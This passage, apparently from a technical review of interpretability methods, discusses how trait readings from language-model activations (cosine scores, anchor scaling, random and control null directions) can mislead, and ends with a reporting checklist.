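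### Similarity between whole activations

Normalizing the activation's length doesn't help if the score compares the wrong parts of it. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this with three chat models in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They wrote 30 personas differing in formality, expertise, emotion and field of work, and had each model play every persona in 20 conversations of 15 turns. They tried to identify the persona from the activation just before the model's reply.

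One method predicted the persona by a vote among the ten activations with the highest cosine similarity. Another trained a linear probe. A third projected the activations onto the ten directions that mattered most to the probe and then used the same vote, and a control did this with the ten directions of greatest variance. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the personas, so guessing gives 0.50.

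| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours, whole activation | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine neighbours, probe's ten directions | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine neighbours, ten directions of greatest variance | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mean norm | 39.6 | 783.2 | 22.7 |
| Mean cosine of random pairs | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The probe shows that Qwen and Mistral represent the persona, although cosine neighbours give little sign of it. Differences in norm don't explain the gap. Norms varied by only 9% to 11% within each model, and nearest neighbours worked almost as well with Euclidean distance, which depends on norm, as with cosine. Subtracting the mean activation changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, and removing the directions of greatest variance didn't help either.

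Sun and colleagues prefer the explanation that the persona occupies a small part of the activation, while the cosine between two whole activations depends on everything in them, including topic and wording. The comparison between the probe and the cosine neighbours isn't quite even, because the coordinates were standardized for the probe but apparently not for the neighbours. Sun and colleagues list centring and removing leading directions among their corrections, but not standardizing the full activation, which Timkey and van Schijndel found effective.

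The probe's advantage was only 0.03 to 0.09 on single sentences from SST-5, a collection of film reviews graded on five levels of sentiment, compared with 0.18 to 0.23 for personas. Restricting the neighbours to the probe's directions lowered their score in two of the three models.

The result counts against using the similarity of whole activations to decide whether two texts share a trait. This objection does not apply to the cosine score as a trait reading, because that score compares an activation with one chosen direction, and the choice of direction excludes the irrelevant content from the numerator.

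### Common scales for different traits

Even within one model, projections onto different trait directions can have very different ranges. To put every trait on a scale from −1 to 1, Karny and colleagues had a language model write 50 system prompts per trait, each one to five sentences long. Half were meant to express the trait as strongly as possible and half to express its opposite. The researchers divided positive scores by the highest score among these prompts and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest.

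The endpoints of this scale depend on the most extreme prompt in a small sample, and its zero is still the zero of the raw projection. If the highest score in model A from the earlier example were 4.0, neutral text would score 0.60 and the text under test 0.75, and a user would see a strong trait in both.

This matters for one of their main conclusions, that people misjudge how the chatbots they design will behave. They asked 80 participants to design chatbots and predict the chatbots' traits. After conversion to the same scale, the predictions differed significantly from the scores on eleven of fifteen traits. Some of the mismatch could come from the scale, because a shifted zero would make every participant appear to err in the same direction. The scores did rise with the trait strength requested in the prompt, but much more reliably for some traits than others. The requested strength explained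 73% to 90% of the variance for empathy, toxicity and three others, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses two anchors instead. It averages activations under prompts that promote the trait, prompts that discourage it and neutral prompts, and measures how far the neutral average lies along the line from one anchor to the other:

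position = (p_neutral − p_negative) / (p_positive − p_negative)

Here p is the projection of each average onto the trait direction. If the three projections are 2.4, 1.0 and 5.0, the position is 0.35. Multiplying every activation by the same number or adding the same vector to all of them leaves the position unchanged, so the method removes both the norm and the offset.

To convert the position into a trait score, the paper uses another language model to rate the replies under the two anchor prompts from 0 to 100. If the ratings average 10 and 90, a neutral position of 0.35 gives a score of 10 + 0.35 × 80 = 38. This assumes the rating rises in proportion to the projection between the anchors. The method also sets positions below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which hides cases where neutral behaviour lies outside the anchors.

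Positions are comparable between models only if the anchor prompts have equally strong effects in both. If one model follows the instruction to be disagreeable and another largely ignores it, the same neutral behaviour gets a different position in each. The position also has no measure of spread, so it can't show whether 0.35 differs from 0.30 by more than chance.

Rescaling scores to their observed range can also hide how small the differences are in a plot. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rescales each model's scores using their minimum and maximum across all layers. The resulting plots show at which depth two groups separate, but a model whose cosine scores span 0.02 fills the plot just as fully as one whose scores span 0.5.

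### What a random direction would score

Interpreting a reading requires a null distribution, the range of values that would occur without any relation to the trait. The usual null uses directions drawn uniformly at random. In d dimensions, the cosine between such a direction and any fixed vector has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and about 99.7% of random directions fall within three standard deviations, or ±0.047. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search systems, derives the exact distribution and uses this three-standard-deviation limit as its significance threshold.

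The formula is accurate even when the fixed vector is far from random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared gradients over roughly ten billion parameters with a random direction and measured a spread of 0.0000086, close to the formula's 0.00001.

But the test is too easy to pass. In the two-model example, with 4,096 dimensions, the text's cosine scores of 0.05 and 0.06 both exceed 0.047, but so does model B's average for neutral text, 0.059. A difference in means isn't a random direction, because it comes from activations, which vary mostly along a small number of directions. Two vectors with large components along these directions will often have a sizeable cosine even if they represent unrelated things.

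An effective dimension describes how much this matters:

d_eff = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are measured along the principal directions of the data. The formula appears in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), which is about quantum computing, but the geometry is the same. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance, the effective dimension is 4,096. If ten have a variance of 400 and the rest have a variance of 1, the effective dimension drops to 41. The typical cosine between two random vectors drawn from the distribution then rises from 0.016 to about 0.16, so a cosine of 0.10 would be unremarkable.

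Measurements in a real model show differences at least this large. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a direction against sycophancy from 128 pairs of examples at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with three sets of 320 null directions. The first set had random orientations, and the second lay at random within the span of the eight directions of greatest variance. For the third, they randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which was supposed to remove the trait while keeping the rest of the construction.

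| Null directions | Spread of cosines with the trait direction | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more | Number with a larger steering effect than the trait direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orientation | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Within the top eight directions | 0.34 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

If the trait direction lay entirely within the top eight directions, the second spread would be 1/√8, or 0.35. The measured spread is 0.34, which implies that nearly all of the trait direction lies within those eight.

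The third spread arises because random signs cancel only on average. If most pairs differ mainly along the trait direction, any remainder still points along it, forwards or backwards, and rescaling the vector to a standard size restores its length. Luo and colleagues show that the spread is approximately the typical size of a pair's difference along the trait direction divided by the typical size of the whole difference, which was 0.61 here. This ratio doesn't shrink as the number of pairs grows, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the spread.

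The four null directions that outperformed the trait direction were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The trait direction's average effect passed a formal test against the first two sets of nulls and narrowly failed against the third. The full test also compared the weakest effects among the test items with each null. This part failed against all three sets, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often this part would detect a real effect, so the failure isn't evidence that the effect is absent. They keep the negative verdict despite the overlap in direction because the comparison with reversed pairs remains valid under its own assumptions, but they recommend publishing the null's cosines with the trait direction alongside the result.

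Averaging over null directions can hide such overlap. Raj compared steering vectors with random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. Across 109 settings, the real directions had a mean effect of 0.124, while all three nulls averaged near zero. But null directions with strong individual effects would also average near zero if they pointed along the trait as often as against it. Raj also compared each setting with the extremes of its null, but with only 20 directions per null, a direction unrelated to the behaviour would have a larger effect than all of them about 5% of the time.

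It is better to compare a trait reading with controls like those Tsatsos used than with random directions, because directions built from the same activations with unrelated labels share the data's large coordinates and its few dominant directions. If a direction for topic or prompt length gives as large a reading as the sycophancy direction, the reading isn't evidence of sycophancy in particular.

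### What to report

The following details let a reader convert a published score into most of the other conventions, or recognize that two scores can't be compared.

1. Give the exact site of extraction, including the layer, the sublayer and whether the activation has passed through a normalization layer. Software can make this easy to get wrong. As Tsatsos notes, the widely used HuggingFace library returns unnormalized activations for every layer of Qwen2 and Llama models except the last, which it returns after the final normalization.
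2. Name the tokens that enter the score and any that the analysis excludes, since one attention-sink token can dominate an average.
3. State whether the analysis subtracts a mean, and from which texts that mean comes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) rebuilds its directions for pain, fear and other states twice, once against neutral sentences and once against control sentences, so that a reader can see whether the choice matters.
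4. Report the length of the difference in means, whether the score uses it at that length or at length one, and how well two halves of the data agree on its direction. In the cross-modal study, most directions from two halves had a cosine of at least 0.91, but some had only 0.45 to 0.84. Two models' directions can't be expected to agree better than a direction agrees with itself.
5. List the mean and standard deviation of the norm at each layer, separately for each model and each kind of text.
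6. Describe the neutral prompts, and give their number and the mean and standard deviation of their projections.
7. Explain how the null directions were built, how many there were, and how their cosines with the trait direction were distributed.
8. Repeat the main comparison under a second convention that removes a different kind of difference. When Vigneaux and colleagues did this for grammar in GPT-2, the best point in the network moved by a single sublayer, from the sixteenth to the fifteenth.

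If the verdict changes at the last step, the cause depends on which two conventions disagree. If a trait is stronger by raw projection but not by cosine, the difference comes from longer activations. If it is stronger by cosine but not by z-score, as in model B, the difference comes from an offset that neutral text shares. If two directions agree closely in the original coordinates but not after standardization, a few large coordinates are probably responsible. If the trait appears under every convention but control directions score just as high, the probe is detecting something that the texts share for another reason.
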